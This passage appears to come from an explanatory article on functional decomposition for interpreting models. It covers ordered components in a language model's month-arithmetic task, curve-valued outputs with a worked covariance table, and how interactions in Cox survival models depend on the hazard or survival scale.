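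The researchers also tested whether the model uses the order within a component. At layers 15 to 17, replacing the average vector for one difference B − A with the average vector for another made the correspondingly shifted answer more likely. From layer 18, the same operation worked with the average vectors for D. The interaction of A and B also carried over between subjects. When the researchers removed it from prompts about months, the model lost accuracy, and substituting the interaction from prompts about hours restored much of that accuracy.

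Unexpectedly, keeping only the mean and the three-way interaction in later layers improved the model's accuracy, perhaps because the other components interfere with the answer. Isolating the interaction for one prompt requires running the other combinations too, so this is not yet a practical way to improve a model.

The researchers repeated their experiments on seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and with weekdays, hours and musical notes where the models' vocabularies allowed it. They computed the variance over a complete grid of months in fixed sentences, so the shares describe how the model represents this task, not how it represents months in ordinary text. The number of prompts also grows quickly, since adding a fourth month would require 20,736.

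### Outputs that are curves

Many models predict a curve, such as electricity demand over a day or a patient's blood values over the next 24 hours. An analyst can decompose the prediction at each time point separately, but this ignores how the time points are related. *A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs* (Langbein, Koenen and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole curve as one output. Each component is then also a curve, and a covariance for each pair of times replaces the single variance.

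To reduce these covariances to one number, the analyst weights them and adds them up. Counting only the covariance of each time with itself gives the sum of the separate variances. Counting all pairs equally gives the variance of the curve's total over time. Take two independent standard normal features and a model that predicts x1 + 2x2 in the morning and x1 − x2 in the evening:

| Quantity | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Whole output |
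|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in the morning | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Variance in the evening | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of the two variances | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Covariance of the morning value with the day's total | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Covariance of the evening value with the day's total | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Variance of the day's total | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Feature 2 explains 71% of the summed variances but only 20% of the variance of the total, because its morning and evening effects partly cancel. For electricity demand, the first figure suits a planner who needs enough capacity at every hour, and the second suits a planner who buys energy for the whole day.

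Langbein and colleagues prove that when the explained quantity is the prediction itself, a feature with a larger effect than another at every time also has the larger effect under any non-negative weighting of the times. They note that this guarantee fails for variances, as in the example, where feature 2 has at least as much variance as feature 1 at both times but ranks second for the total.

The table also contains a negative value, although the features are independent. Sensitivity analysts had already defined an index for a single time that divides a feature's covariance with the total by the whole output's covariance with the total. In the evening, it is 200% for feature 1 and −100% for feature 2. Independence makes the components of different feature groups uncorrelated, but the morning and evening values of one component can still be negatively correlated.

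### Survival predictions

Survival models predict the time until an event such as death. Their output can be a hazard, which is the current rate of the event among those still at risk, or the probability of surviving to a given time. In their separate paper on survival models, Langbein and colleagues show that this choice changes which interactions appear.

The widely used Cox model adds up the effects of the features on the logarithm of the hazard, so it has no interactions on that scale, but it can have them on the scale of the hazard itself. If each of two risk factors doubles the hazard, a patient with both has 4 times the baseline hazard, whereas additive effects would give 3 times. If the factors are independent and each occurs in half of the patients, this interaction makes up 5% of the variance of the hazard.

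On the survival scale, even the sign of the interaction changes over time. When 90% of patients with neither factor are still alive, 66% of those with both are, which is 6 percentage points below the additive prediction of 72%. The interaction is zero when 62% of patients with neither factor are alive. By the time that figure has fallen to 37%, survival among patients with both factors is 11 points above the additive prediction. An analyst who finds an interaction in survival probabilities should therefore check the log-hazard before concluding that one risk factor changes how the other works.

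An interaction that changes over time can also make a constant effect appear to change. If the log-hazard contains the term t·x1x2 and x2 has a mean of 1, averaging over an independent x2 leaves t·x1. The main effect of feature 1 then grows over time, although the formula contains that growth only in the interaction with feature 2.

When features are correlated, conditional masking can give an unused feature an effect that seems to grow over time. Suppose the log-hazard is t·x1, and x2 is an unused feature. Both features are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8. The conditional component of x2 is then 0.8t·x2, whereas its marginal component is zero. A plot of the conditional component would make x2 look like a risk factor whose effect strengthens over time, although x2 only predicts x1, the feature the hazard depends on.

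In these examples, the variance is taken over all patients at the start. A feature that explains a large share of the variance of the hazard in year ten explains differences across that original group, including patients who the model predicts will probably have died by then. To describe the patients still at risk in year ten, the analyst would have to weight each patient by the predicted probability of surviving until then. This weighting can introduce correlations between features that were independent at the start.
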